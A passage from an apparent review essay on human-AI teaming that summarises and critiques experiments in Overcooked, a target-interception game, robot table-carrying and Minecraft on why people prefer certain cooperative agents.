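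Mistakes are also easier to repair in a kitchen. If a Hanabi partner throws away the only yellow 5, the team can't get those points back. If a cook picks up the wrong ingredient, they can put it down again. Yang and colleagues calculated that one cook working alone needs at least 137 steps to complete a burrito in their open kitchen and 172 in the most spread-out one. A game has 1,200 steps, so even an entire ruined order would cost between 11 and 14 per cent of the time. (In kitchens like Forced Coordination, one cook can't finish an order alone, so a bad partner does more damage.)

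The most important difference between Overcooked and Hanabi may be that in Overcooked, the behaviour that annoys people also lowers the score. An agent that stands in a doorway delays both the human and the soup. In Hanabi, an agent can ignore hints, baffle its partner and still finish with 24 points. Team score and teammate rating should therefore correlate more closely in Overcooked, even if players care about the same things in both games.

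A simple model of a traffic jam shows how predictability helps here. Two cooks meet head-on in a corridor that is one square wide. At each step, each cook either pushes forward or backs up, and the jam clears only if exactly one of them backs up. If the agent backs up with probability $a$ and the human with probability $h$, the chance of clearing the jam at that step is

$$a(1-h) + h(1-a).$$

If the agent chooses at random ($a = 0.5$), the chance of clearing the jam at each step is one half whatever the human does, and the jam lasts two steps on average. If the agent always backs up and the human knows it, the human pushes forward and the jam clears at once. The jam clears just as quickly with an agent that never backs up, as long as the human knows to give way. But if the human doesn't know what the agent will do and chooses at random, the chance is still one half, however consistent the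 agent is. So the agent's consistency only helps once the human has learned its habit, much like a convention in Hanabi. In a corridor, the human sees that habit at every encounter.

An agent that never gives way would be predictable and might score well, but people would probably agree with the statement "The agent frequently got in my way". Adaptation could matter more than consistency here. In another kitchen, Cramped Room, one version of CECP tends to keep clear of its partner when the partner is poorly trained. If it does the same with people, a clumsy beginner would collide with it less often.

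The ratings from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation, since people found CECP less obstructive and less frustrating. But the study doesn't establish that being obstructed caused the frustration, because slow deliveries or an agent that did too little may also have frustrated people. Counting blocked moves in the game logs would show whether the players who lost the most time to collisions were also the most frustrated.

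How much players notice a delay may also depend on the pace of the game. Burrito-PO runs at ten steps per second, so players have little time to think about what the agent is doing. Sheng and Paleja's game advanced only after everyone had chosen a move, and 400 steps usually took three to six minutes. A ten-step jam takes up 2.5 per cent of that game and less than 1 per cent of a Burrito-PO game, but players in the slower game have time to watch the agent and work out a response.

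In Burrito-PO, players often couldn't see their partner, yet most still ranked the highest-scoring agent first, so being able to see the partner doesn't seem to fully explain the difference from Hanabi. But players could see the chopped meat and clean plates their partner left behind, which may have been enough to show them that it was helping.

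## Target interception: a top-scoring agent that few people chose

In Overcooked, a cook who gets in their partner's way usually also lowers the team's score. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which an agent can spoil its partner's plan without lowering the team's score much. People preferred agents that took the human's moves into account over one that only maximised its own points, and one of the preferred agents earned the team about as many points as that agent did. All five agents follow rules written by people, so the preference was not about whether an agent was learned.

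### Catching targets

The game takes place inside a circle. Targets worth 0 to 15 points drift across it in straight lines, and low-value targets are more common than high-value ones. The human clicks on a target, and the game steers the human's avatar to the best point for catching it. The agent controls a second avatar. Each target can be caught only once, and both players' points count towards the team score. The screen shows the team score and each player's score.

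When a player catches a target, no replacement appears until the caught target would have left the circle. Catching targets faster therefore doesn't bring in more of them, and every target the agent takes is one fewer for the human.

Mayer and colleagues call it a steal when the agent catches a target that the human had marked first. Suppose the human is heading for a 10-point target and the agent gets there first. The team still earns the 10 points and loses only the extra points the two players could have earned by going for different targets, but the human has made the trip for nothing.

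The 287 participants took part online for about 25 minutes and received $5 each. Each played with two of the five agents. They played one three-minute round with each agent when the circle held at most five targets, and another when it held up to 15. The agents changed colour between the two conditions, so participants had reason to think they were playing with four different agents. After each pair of rounds, they rated both agents on eight statements, chose the one they preferred to play with and explained their choice.

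### One search algorithm, five agents

All five agents use the same search algorithm. It works out every possible sequence of up to three catches, which means 85 sequences with five targets on the screen and 2,955 with 15. It then picks the sequence with the highest value

$$\sum_{k} v_k \times 0.9^{K_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the number of points for the $k$th target in the sequence and $K_k$ is the number of new targets likely to appear before the agent turns to it. The discount reflects the chance that something better will turn up in the meantime.

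Suppose a plan consists of targets worth 6, 9 and 5 points, and the program predicts one new target before the second catch and two before the third. The plan is worth $6 + 8.1 + 4.05 = 18.15$ points. The agent recalculates constantly, but it switches only if a new plan is at least 20 per cent better, which here means 21.78 points or more, so it would not switch to one worth 20. In pilot studies, people found the agents erratic when the threshold was lower and rigid when it was higher.

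The *Ignorant* agent uses only this algorithm. It has no information about which target the human has clicked, so it may well chase the same one.

*Omit* does have that information. It leaves out the human's target, and any others the human will catch on the way, before it starts planning. If the human clicks on something else, the old target becomes available to the agent again. The other three agents each add something to Omit:

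- *Divide* also keeps to the half of the circle that the human is not in, and redraws the dividing line as the human moves.
- *Delay* pauses before choosing its next target. The pause follows a running average of the human's last five response times, so the agent no longer gains from deciding faster.
- *Bottom-Feeder* reverses the values of the targets and goes for the cheapest ones, which leaves the valuable ones to the human.

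Omit, Divide and Bottom-Feeder respond to where the human is and what they have just clicked, but they would treat any two people in the same situation alike. Only Delay is adaptive in the stricter sense, because it would pause longer for someone who had been slow so far than for someone who had been fast.

### Scores and choices

With few targets, teams scored highest with Ignorant and almost as high with Omit. With many targets, teams scored slightly higher with Omit than with Ignorant, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the other one they had worked with, and how often they chose it when the other one was Ignorant.

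| Agent | Few targets: all pairings | Few targets: against Ignorant | Many targets: all pairings | Many targets: against Ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit | 65% | 82% | 62% | 71% |
| Divide | 49% | 76% | 68% | 86% |
| Delay | 50% | 79% | 54% | 79% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 82% | 44% | 71% |
| Ignorant | 20% | – | 23% | – |

Ignorant lost to every other agent in both conditions. The order of the other four is much less certain, because only about 29 people compared each of the ten possible pairs. A gap as small as that between Bottom-Feeder's 67 per cent and Omit's 65 per cent is no evidence that people preferred Bottom-Feeder.

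The most informative comparison is between Ignorant and Omit, because they have the same search algorithm, speed and threshold for changing plans. The only difference is that Omit leaves the human's targets alone. The team lost few or no points because of this rule, and most people who worked with both agents preferred Omit.

Leaving a target alone probably hurts performance more when targets are scarce. With five targets on the screen, the one Omit leaves alone is a large share of the total, and the human may fail to catch it because the meeting point can lie outside the circle. With 15 targets, Omit can nearly always find another good one.

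Ignorant plans as if it were playing alone, so it maximises its own catches rather than the team's score, although Mayer and colleagues describe it as performance-maximising. An agent that maximised the team score would predict what the human was about to catch and go elsewhere, unless it expected the human to miss. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points a team must give up for a partner that people like, though with many targets, choosing Omit seems to lose the team no points.

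### The Bradley-Terry model of choice

To find out what lay behind the choices, Mayer and colleagues used a *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard way to analyse comparisons between two items. It gives each agent a utility $U$, a number for how attractive it is, and assumes that only the difference between the two utilities matters:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = U_X - U_Y.$$

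With few targets, 82 per cent of people chose Omit over Ignorant, which puts Omit's utility $\log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52$ above Ignorant's. Similarly, 76 per cent chose Divide over Ignorant, a utility difference of 1.15. Omit's utility is therefore 0.37 above Divide's, so the model predicts that 59 per cent of people would choose Omit over Divide, and 57 per cent did. The same calculation predicts that 55 per cent would choose Omit over Delay, but 77 per cent did. With so few people per pair, chance could account for that gap.

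The next step is to explain the utilities by what happened in the game. If each utility is a weighted sum of measurements, the equation becomes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i (x_i - y_i),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of the $i$th measurement for the two agents, $\beta_i$ is its weight, and $\beta_0$ allows for a general preference for whichever agent came first. The table gives the weights for the objective measurements. Beside each is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a model that includes the measurement with one that leaves it out. Values above 3 count as moderate evidence that the measurement matters, and values below one third as moderate evidence that it doesn't.

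| Measurement | Few targets: weight | Bayes factor | Many targets: weight | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's score | 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Agent's score | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Difference between the two scores | −0.30 | 7.1 | −0.47 | 272 |
| Steals by the agent | −0.75 | 8,102 | −0.20 | 2.5 |
| Crossings of the two players' paths | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.6 |

Neither player's score predicted which agent people chose. People tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own, and when there were few targets, they avoided the agent that stole more of them. The model's weight for steals was −0.75, so one extra unit on its scale for steals turns an even choice into about 32 to 68 against the agent. Crossing paths had no clear effect, so people seem to have objected to losing the target rather than to having the agent nearby.

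The regression doesn't quite establish Mayer and colleagues' conclusion that performance doesn't drive preferences. The Bayes factors for the scores are all close to 1, so the data provide little evidence for or against an effect of score. The score difference is also calculated from both scores. When the agent is ahead, each extra point for the human narrows the difference by one, so part of any preference people have for scoring higher themselves would show up as a dislike of inequality.

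People's choices are better evidence that they weren't simply trying to maximise their own scores. With few targets, people scored highest alongside Delay, but 77 per cent of those who played with both Delay and Omit chose Omit. With many targets, they scored highest alongside Bottom-Feeder, but only 16 per cent chose it over Omit.

### How well ratings and measurements predicted choice

Mayer and colleagues then fitted the model to 90 per cent of the choices and used it to predict the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every choice once. The model was right 62 per cent of the time in both conditions when it used the objective measurements. When it used the participants' ratings, it was right 84 per cent of the time with few targets and 81 per cent with many.

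An accuracy of 62 per cent is about what a much simpler rule would achieve. Four of the ten pairs include Ignorant. Someone who always bets against Ignorant, and tosses a coin for the other six pairs, would be right

$$0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.62$$

of the time with few targets, if all pairs were equally common. With many targets, the figure is 61 per cent. So the objective measurements may have done little more than identify the Ignorant agent, which made the most steals. A stricter test would look only at people who had played with the same two agents, and ask whether those who suffered more steals from one of them were less likely to choose it.

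The accuracy of the ratings is also less impressive than it looks, because participants rated the two agents side by side and chose between them immediately afterwards. With many targets, the best predictor of choice was "The bot was fun to play with", which is nearly the same as saying they would like to play with it again. With few targets, the best predictors were feeling like a team and having a similar playing style. The ratings record participants' preferences more precisely than the game data do, but they don't explain why participants had those preferences.

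Ratings for a similar playing style and for "The bot understood my intentions" helped predict people's choices in both conditions. Ratings of the agent's competence didn't clearly help in either. With few targets, people rated Ignorant about as competent as Divide and Delay, but mostly chose Divide or Delay over it. In the 2021 Hanabi study, by contrast, participants called the partner they liked the better player, although the scores didn't support this.

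*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) found a similar gap between impressions and performance with learned agents in Coins, a game that gives players partly conflicting interests. How warm and how competent an agent seemed predicted people's preferences better than its objective performance did. This held for the preferences people stated and for choices that had consequences, which Mayer and colleagues didn't test.

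### Consideration, fairness and the wish to contribute

In their written explanations, participants mostly talked about teamwork. One praised an agent because "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target". Another liked a partner that "didn't try to fight for them". These comments suggest that people valued *consideration*, meaning the agent left them the targets they had picked. The comparison between Omit and Ignorant supports this, since Omit's extra rule makes it considerate in this way. But the same rule probably also evened out the scores, so the comparison alone can't rule out fairness as the explanation.

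Fairness could mean equal scores, or it could mean that each player's score matches what they put in. *Equity theory*, which *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* uses to design a fairness measure for such teams, takes the second view. According to this theory, which comes from Adams, a distribution between two people is fair if

$$\frac{\text{outcomes}_1}{\text{inputs}_1} = \frac{\text{outcomes}_2}{\text{inputs}_2}.$$

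*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) counts a person's capabilities as inputs, while Adams also included effort. Suppose the human earns 150 points from 30 catches and the agent earns 300 from 60. Both get 5 points per catch, so if catches stand for effort, this is fair under equity theory. The difference used in the regression would still be 150 points.

People preferred Omit to Delay, by 77 to 23 per cent with few targets and 65 to 35 with many. Delay is Omit without the advantage of faster decisions, so this is some evidence that people weren't mainly looking for a fair contest. Perhaps the pauses made Delay look sluggish, or perhaps people didn't mind a faster partner as long as it left their targets alone.

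Mayer and colleagues also report that people disliked falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. We could write such a preference as a penalty

$$a\max(A-H,\,0) + b\max(H-A,\,0),$$

where $H$ and $A$ are the human's and the agent's scores and $a$ is larger than $b$. The regression can't test this, because it gives a lead of 50 points the same weight whoever holds it. The claim rests on a plot of average scores for the five agents in the two conditions, which is only ten points.

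The researchers think people want to make a meaningful contribution. That would explain why they rejected an agent that took their targets, and why Bottom-Feeder did badly when there were many targets. It collected the lowest-value targets while better ones drifted past, leaving nearly all the useful work to the human, and people rated it the least competent of the five agents. The same behaviour was popular when there were few targets, because somebody had to collect the low-value ones.

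If this is right, people wanted a real share of the work rather than the largest one. The ratings weakly fit this reading. Agreement with "I contributed more to the team's performance" didn't clearly predict choice in either condition, and its weight was negative when there were few targets. The questionnaire had no statement about whether the person's contribution mattered, so it couldn't directly measure the wish for a real share.

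Individual scores may have made fairness and contribution matter more in the target game than they do in other games. Hanabi has no individual scores, so a dislike of unequal scores can't explain why its players preferred SmartBot. Showing only the team's score in the target game would reveal how much of the effect depends on displaying individual scores.

### Where predictability comes in

Ratings of "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between the five agents, so the average person didn't reject Ignorant because its goals were unclear. With every agent, a coloured marker showed which target each player was pursuing. This made all five agents' intentions very easy to understand, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an agent whose intentions were harder to understand.

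The questionnaire had no statement about predictability. Every agent also had the 20 per cent threshold, which Mayer and colleagues included partly to make the agents predictable enough for people to plan around. This removed the most erratic behaviour before the comparison began. The results are therefore compatible with people caring a great deal about predictability and finding enough of it in all five agents.

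Omit may have been harder to anticipate than Ignorant in one respect, since it changes course when the human clicks on the target it was heading for. But it makes the result of the human's own click more certain. A person who clicks on a target within reach can count on Omit to leave it alone, whereas with Ignorant they have to judge who will arrive first. People's apparent preference for a considerate agent could partly be a preference for being able to carry out a plan.

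An agent that steals by a simple, announced rule would help separate the two. It might take every target worth 10 points or more, even if the human had already clicked on it, and never touch the rest. People could then predict which targets they would lose and stop chasing them. If they still strongly preferred Omit when the team scores were similar, predictability would be a poor explanation for the preference.

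## Partners that change while the human is still learning

A person can learn a consistent partner's habits, even odd ones. An adaptive partner creates the *two-learner problem*: it may change its habits while the person is still learning them, and the person is changing too, so what the agent has learned about the person also goes out of date.

### Two learners in a hallway

Suppose a human and a robot meet head-on on the north side of a hallway wide enough for two. Each expects the other to stay there, so both move to the south side and block each other again. If both keep reasoning this way, they keep switching sides together and never get past. But if the robot stays on the north side, the human moves south once and walks past.

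The same thing happens, less drastically, when the two switch sides only most of the time. Like the two cooks in the narrow corridor, they get past each other only when exactly one of them gives way. If each switches with probability 0.9 after a blocked step, the chance that only one does is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ per step, compared with 0.9 if the robot never switches. The robot could also switch only after two blocked steps in a row, because a human who switches after the first will already be past it.

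In an experiment with 60 participants, Flathmann and McNeese found that people actively adapt around their AI teammates even when those teammates change (*Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*). Designers therefore can't avoid the problem by assuming that the human will stay the same.

A robot that never moves works well in the hallway because both sides are equally good. It's harder to know what the robot should do when its plan is better than the human's but the human doesn't know that.

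### When a robot should insist

Robotics researchers worked on this case well before most of the recent game experiments. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied a human and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot does better facing the door (goal A), because its forward sensor then has a view of the way ahead. A newcomer may prefer that it face away (goal B).

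Nikolaidis and colleagues assume in their model that the human follows one plan at a time and remembers only the last few steps. If the robot has mostly followed a different plan during those steps, the human switches to it with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise sticks to their own. They call $\alpha$ the person's *adaptability*, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches at once.

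The robot doesn't know a new partner's $\alpha$, so it starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely and learns from what the person does. Leaving aside a small allowance for random moves, if the person has refused to switch $n$ times,

$$P(\alpha \mid n \text{ refusals}) \propto (1-\alpha)^n.$$

The robot's average estimate of $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one refusal and to 0.17 after two.

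An invented example shows how this estimate affects the robot's choice. Suppose goal A is worth 10 points and goal B 8, and each further step of disagreement lowers the value of either by 5 per cent. If the robot gives way now, the team gets 8 points. If it insists for one more step and then gives way if necessary, the team can expect

$$0.95\,\big(10\bar\alpha + 8(1-\bar\alpha)\big),$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average estimate. That comes to 8.55 points at the start, 8.08 after one refusal and 7.92 after two. The robot therefore insists twice and then gives way.

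The same model can also produce simpler robots. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a companion study with a robot arm, describes two of them. A robot that assumes an $\alpha$ of 1 always heads for the best goal, while one that assumes an $\alpha$ of 0 and treats both goals as equally good helps the person towards whichever goal they want.

### The table-carrying experiment

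Nikolaidis and colleagues tested three policies online with 69 participants, each working with one robot. Participants clicked buttons to turn a simulated table, which moved only if the robot turned it the same way. The researchers tilted the table at the start to make goal B look closer, and left out anyone who preferred goal A from the beginning.

| Robot | What it did | Participants who ended at goal A |
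|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always turned towards A | All, because they couldn't finish otherwise |
| Mutually adapting | Insisted on A, but gave way to people who kept refusing | 57% |
| Human-following | Learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them | 26% |

The fixed robot got the best result by design, but participants agreed more strongly that the mutually adapting robot was trustworthy ($p = 0.048$). The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers found no significant difference on the two other statements, about satisfaction and collaboration, and correcting for testing all three would make the trust result non-significant too. Participants' comments do fit the trust result, however. A fifth of those with the fixed robot criticised its behaviour, while about a quarter of those with the mutually adapting robot said that it anticipated or understood their moves.

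The mutually adapting robot's advantage over the human-following one has more support. More people reached the better goal with it, and their ratings of its trustworthiness were not meaningfully worse. The researchers treated any drop of less than half a point on a five-point scale as not meaningful. A later summary, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), also reports better team performance and comparable trust in experiments on social navigation and shared control of a robot.

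The two-learner problem arose in a pilot study with 30 people, in which the robot considered only the previous step. In 23 per cent of the runs, the robot and the human kept switching plans at the same time, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied.

Suppose the human is aiming for B and the robot for A. Both give way at once, so the robot turns towards B and the human towards A. The human then returns to their original plan, B. Because the robot's own last move was towards B, it wrongly infers that the human is following its lead and is adaptable, so it persists with A. For the main experiment, the researchers had the robot consider the last three steps, which let it recognise such a return as stubbornness.

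### People learn that the robot gives way

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people to become more willing to follow the robot as they came to trust it. They had 43 people carry the table four times, and halfway through they reset the robot's estimate of each person's adaptability. Those who had refused to switch to the robot's way in the first half trusted the robot more by the end of that half, but only 13 per cent of them switched in the second. They had also become more confident in their own ability to do the task, which gave them less reason to try the robot's way.

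In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who hadn't given way with the table, 79 per cent didn't give way in the hallway either, compared with half of those who had followed the robot's plan. Some who didn't give way either time explained that the robot had switched last time and they expected it to do so again. One participant knew that the robot would eventually move, "so I stood my ground".

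These people understood the robot's adaptation well enough to use it. The robot treated each person's $\alpha$ as a fixed trait, but its behaviour was probably making some of them more stubborn. For those people, knowing what the robot would do made them less likely to choose the better plan.

### CooT: adapting between rounds

*CooT* describes a more recent adaptive agent for Overcooked. Its designers built 36 partner programs with hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still, and trained a suitable teammate for each. CooT then learned to use recordings of five rounds with a partner to predict what the teammate trained for that partner would do in a given situation.

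CooT's network doesn't change during play. After each round, the program adds a recording of that round to CooT's input, and once there are five, it drops the oldest. CooT is therefore adaptive, strictly speaking, but its behavior changes mostly between rounds, so the person has a whole round to get used to each version.

In the human study, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in one kitchen. (The on-screen instructions mention seven agents per kitchen, but participants actually met four.)

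| Agent | Mean score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Participants who ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation agent | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

MEP and HSP trained with varied pools of partners, and the imitation agent copied recorded play. People clearly liked CooT best, but they rated it only slightly more adaptive than MEP, which keeps no record of earlier rounds. CooT also earned the highest score, so people may have liked it more for playing well than for any adaptation they noticed.

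The participants' comments suggest that people are poor judges of whether a partner is adapting. The researchers sorted all 144 comments with a language model and checked the results by hand. Nine comments described CooT as adapting, and three said the same of the imitation agent. But the imitation agent can't adapt, because in a given situation it chooses each action with the same probability, whoever its partner is. One participant wrote that it "learns very fast", and another that it "gets worse in the end". Those participants may have noticed changes in their own play, or the agent may have run into different situations.

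One person complained that CooT "starts to become confusing after rounds". The two-learner problem could explain this, since CooT does change, but the comments about the imitation agent show that people can also get this impression from a partner that doesn't change.

In tests with other programs, CooT took between one and six rounds to recover, and 3.7 on average, when the researchers suddenly replaced its partner with one that had different preferences. If CooT adapts to people at a similar rate, a player in the human study who changed their approach after the third round might have spent most of the remaining five with an agent that was still adjusting to the old approach.

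A longer record of earlier rounds doesn't necessarily help. In one kitchen, CooT averaged 34 points with a record of one round, 41 with five and 36 with seven. Its designers think that older rounds become misleading as the partnership changes. That is plausible with people, but the partners in this test were programs with fixed preferences. The five-point drop also isn't much larger than the variation between training runs.

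### Ratings over three sessions

People's opinion of a partner can also change when the partner stays consistent. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. In 12 teams, the researchers introduced the third member as an advanced AI called Alice, who was really a human expert with a disguised voice, trained to behave consistently. Another ten teams had three ordinary participants.

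Each team met for three sessions at least a day apart. After the first session, people rated Alice lower for helpfulness and leadership than other teams rated the human in the same role. By the third, these differences were no longer significant. Trust in Alice rose significantly from each session to the next.

People came to think better of Alice over the sessions, but neither kind of team's score changed significantly. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in score in the first session, but in the second and third, the teams with Alice steered through significantly fewer rings. People in these teams also pressed their controls more often and talked less.

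Qin and colleagues partly attribute the gap in scores to the AI's limited ability to adapt, but Alice, the supposed AI, was a person trained to behave consistently. That training may have made her less responsive than an ordinary teammate, or people may have behaved differently because they believed she was a machine, and the study can't separate these explanations. Alice also used a monitor instead of a headset, and the researchers ran the all-human teams in an earlier phase instead of assigning teams to conditions at random.

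If people come to like a consistent partner more over several days, a rise in an adaptive agent's ratings is weak evidence that its adaptation is working. Ratings from a single short session may also understate how well people would eventually accept a partner.

### Which changes people say they would accept

An agent can also change its level of autonomy, meaning how much it does without human input. In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues (2023) asked 103 people about an AI teammate's autonomy in ten short incident-response scenarios, and interviewed 22 of them about how an adaptive agent would affect the team.

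They found that how much autonomy the agent should have can depend on the phase of work, based on how closely the team follows formal procedures in that phase and how predictable the tasks are. When the procedures are well defined, designers can set the agent's autonomy in advance and have it change automatically. When the procedures are less clear, the agent needs more human oversight. They also concluded that dynamic, human-like ways of adapting are vital to effective teams.

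Participants judged descriptions, so the study shows what people think they would accept, which may differ from how they would rate a partner after working with it. Also, an agent that changes its autonomy only when the phase changes is responding to the work, not to its particular partner. But the team can easily anticipate such a change because it already knows when each phase begins.

### Adaptation that looks like inconsistency

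Whether a change seems like adaptation or inconsistency depends on whether the person knows what caused it. Suppose a kitchen agent gives way in a doorway if its partner blocked it there in the previous round, and otherwise goes first. A player who knows this rule can predict what the agent will do every time, but to one who doesn't, it seems to give way in some rounds and go first in others for no reason.

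If $A$ is the agent's action, $S$ the situation and $Z$ the agent's record of its partner, the uncertainty that remains once the situation is known splits into two parts:

$$H(A \mid S) = I(A;Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S,Z).$$

The first part comes from adaptation and the second from randomness. If the kitchen agent gives way half the time, the first part is 1 bit and the second is 0. A player who understands the rule and remembers the last round can predict what the agent will do, but one who knows only the situation faces 1 bit of uncertainty, as they would with an agent that tosses a coin.

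The table-carrying robot gave way just after the person had refused a few times, so the cause was obvious. CooT's behaviour, by contrast, can depend on anything in the last five rounds, which total 1,000 steps in the human study. A player may notice that it has changed but is unlikely to know which of their moves caused the change.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on human-agent teams, argues that the field has often overlooked the practical need for adaptability. None of the experiments that do study it varies how adaptive an agent is while keeping the team's score the same. The three table-carrying robots had the same physical abilities, but their policies led to different goals, and the agents compared with CooT differed from it in their training as well as in their ability to adapt.

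CooT's design would allow a closer test. Half the players could work with the normal agent, and the other half with a copy that receives recordings of somebody else's rounds. Both agents would use the same network and change between rounds, but only the normal one would respond to its actual partner. The copy would probably score lower, so the most useful comparison would be between players whose teams scored similarly. If those players still preferred the normal agent, they would seem to value its responsiveness apart from any effect on the score.

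## Partners whose behaviour people can read or set

A person who doesn't know why a partner has changed may mistake its adaptation for inconsistency. Designers could avoid this by showing people the partner's rule or letting them choose how it behaves. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested both with a learned agent in Overcooked. Players found the agent more predictable when they could see its settings, but their enjoyment of working with it clearly increased only when they could also choose those settings.

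### An agent with adjustable preferences

Their training method, *Behavior Shaping*, produces a single agent that can play in many different ways. At the start of each training game, the program draws three random weights: $\omega_1$ for delivering dishes, $\omega_2$ for putting onions in a pot and $\omega_3$ for plating soup. The agent observes these weights along with the kitchen, and its reward at each step is

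$$r' = r + \omega_1 D + \omega_2 N + \omega_3 P.$$

Here $r$ is the team's reward of 1 point per delivered dish. $D$, $N$ and $P$ are 1 if the agent itself has just delivered a dish, put an onion in a pot or plated a soup, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The agent practises with many combinations of weights, so it learns a different way of playing for each.

After training, a person can set each weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage"). If the onion weight is −1 and the others are 0, an agent that loads all three onions for a soup loses 3 points and gains only 1 for the dish, so it does better to serve the soup and let its partner load the onions. If the onion weight is 1, the same work earns it 3 points on top of the 1 for the dish.

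The random weights also vary the agent's training partners. The agent plays with a copy of itself that has its own random weights, so its partner may avoid the pot in one game and stay close to it in the next. Behavior Shaping therefore needs only one agent, whereas fictitious co-play gets its variety from a pool of separate agents.

### A test with the controls hidden

McDonald and Gonzalez first checked that the agent was a good partner when nobody could adjust it. They set all its weights to neutral and had 59 people compare it with an ordinary self-play agent. Each person made ten comparisons, two in each of five kitchens. For each comparison, they played a 45-second round with each agent and chose the one they preferred.

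In four of the five kitchens, people delivered significantly more dishes with the Behavior Shaping agent, and most preferred it. It had no advantage in either respect in the fifth, Forced Coordination, where one cook does all the loading, plating and delivering and the other only passes supplies. The agent played the cook who does the rewarded work, so changing its training partner's weights made little difference to what that partner did. As a result, the agent's training lacked the variety that helped it in the other kitchens.

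As in most of the other Overcooked comparisons between learned agents, people preferred the agents that scored higher. To test whether control matters apart from score, the researchers needed to vary control while keeping the kind of agent the same.

### Seeing the settings and choosing them

The second experiment had 116 participants, who earned a bonus for every dish. It used two controls, one for onions and one for plating and delivery together. Everyone played with three versions of the agent:

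- With the *controllable* partner, participants chose the settings before each round and could see them during play.
- With the *fixed* partner, they could see the settings but not change them. The program had chosen them at random.
- With the *hidden* partner, the program also chose the settings at random, but participants saw nothing and learned only that the partner's behaviour was unspecified.

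Each participant played in two kitchens, with three rounds per partner in each and then a final round with whichever partner they chose. After each of the first nine rounds, they rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable the partner was on a 21-step scale.

McDonald and Gonzalez use a regression to estimate how the ratings would differ if the score, kitchen and settings were the same, rather than comparing the average scores with the three partners. The table shows the estimated differences in steps.

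| Difference | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instead of hidden | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Controllable instead of hidden | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Seeing the settings raised the predictability rating about as much as two extra dishes did, but had no clear effect on enjoyment. The 95 per cent interval for the effect on enjoyment runs from about −0.3 to 0.6 steps, so any increase was probably no larger than the effect of half an extra dish.

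Choosing the settings added another 1.2 steps to both effectiveness and enjoyment, about as much as one extra dish would. After allowing for score, the researchers' model also predicts that most people in every kitchen would choose the controllable partner for the final round.

Participants rated how predictable the agent was, but nobody tested whether they could anticipate its next move. They may also have rated the hidden partner as less predictable simply because the instructions called its behaviour unspecified. A player who learns from a visible setting that the agent won't load onions knows what to expect, but may dislike that behaviour.

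### What people did with the controls

McDonald and Gonzalez think that participants used the controls to make the agent more predictable, even if that meant scoring fewer points. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although other settings earned as much or more. An agent that spends 90 per cent of its time on onions and 10 per cent on serving is more predictable than one that splits its time evenly, with an entropy of 0.47 bits over the two tasks rather than 1 bit.

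But, as with action entropy in Hanabi, an even split between tasks can come from a simple rule. Participants may also have wanted a clear division of labour, with the agent loading and the human serving. That would make the partner easier to anticipate, but it would also give the human a job of their own.

It is also unclear whether people knowingly gave up points. They may not have known which settings scored best, because the two controls allow nine combinations and each participant had only three rounds per kitchen to try them before the final choice. In Forced Coordination, where the agent has to do both jobs, the great majority sensibly encouraged both.

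### Explanations in Minecraft

People can also learn an agent's rule without being able to control it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks. The human built a house from 89 pieces, while the agent collected wood and stone and crafted tools and planks.

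The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as small *decision trees*, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The first question might be whether the chest is short of wood, and the next whether the human is already chopping some. Participants saw one of three displays: no explanation, a status line such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

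In one experiment, 48 people watched games with each display and answered questions every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand how the agent made decisions, the tree more than the status line. Only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the agent would do next, compared with no explanation. Neither explanation affected how well people could tell what was happening at that moment, since they could already see it on the screen.

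In the other experiment, 30 people built the house three times, once with each display. The team's result was the building time, so faster was better. The researchers then divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices, based on how fast they had built the house alone. (The novices were not beginners, since everyone had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft.)

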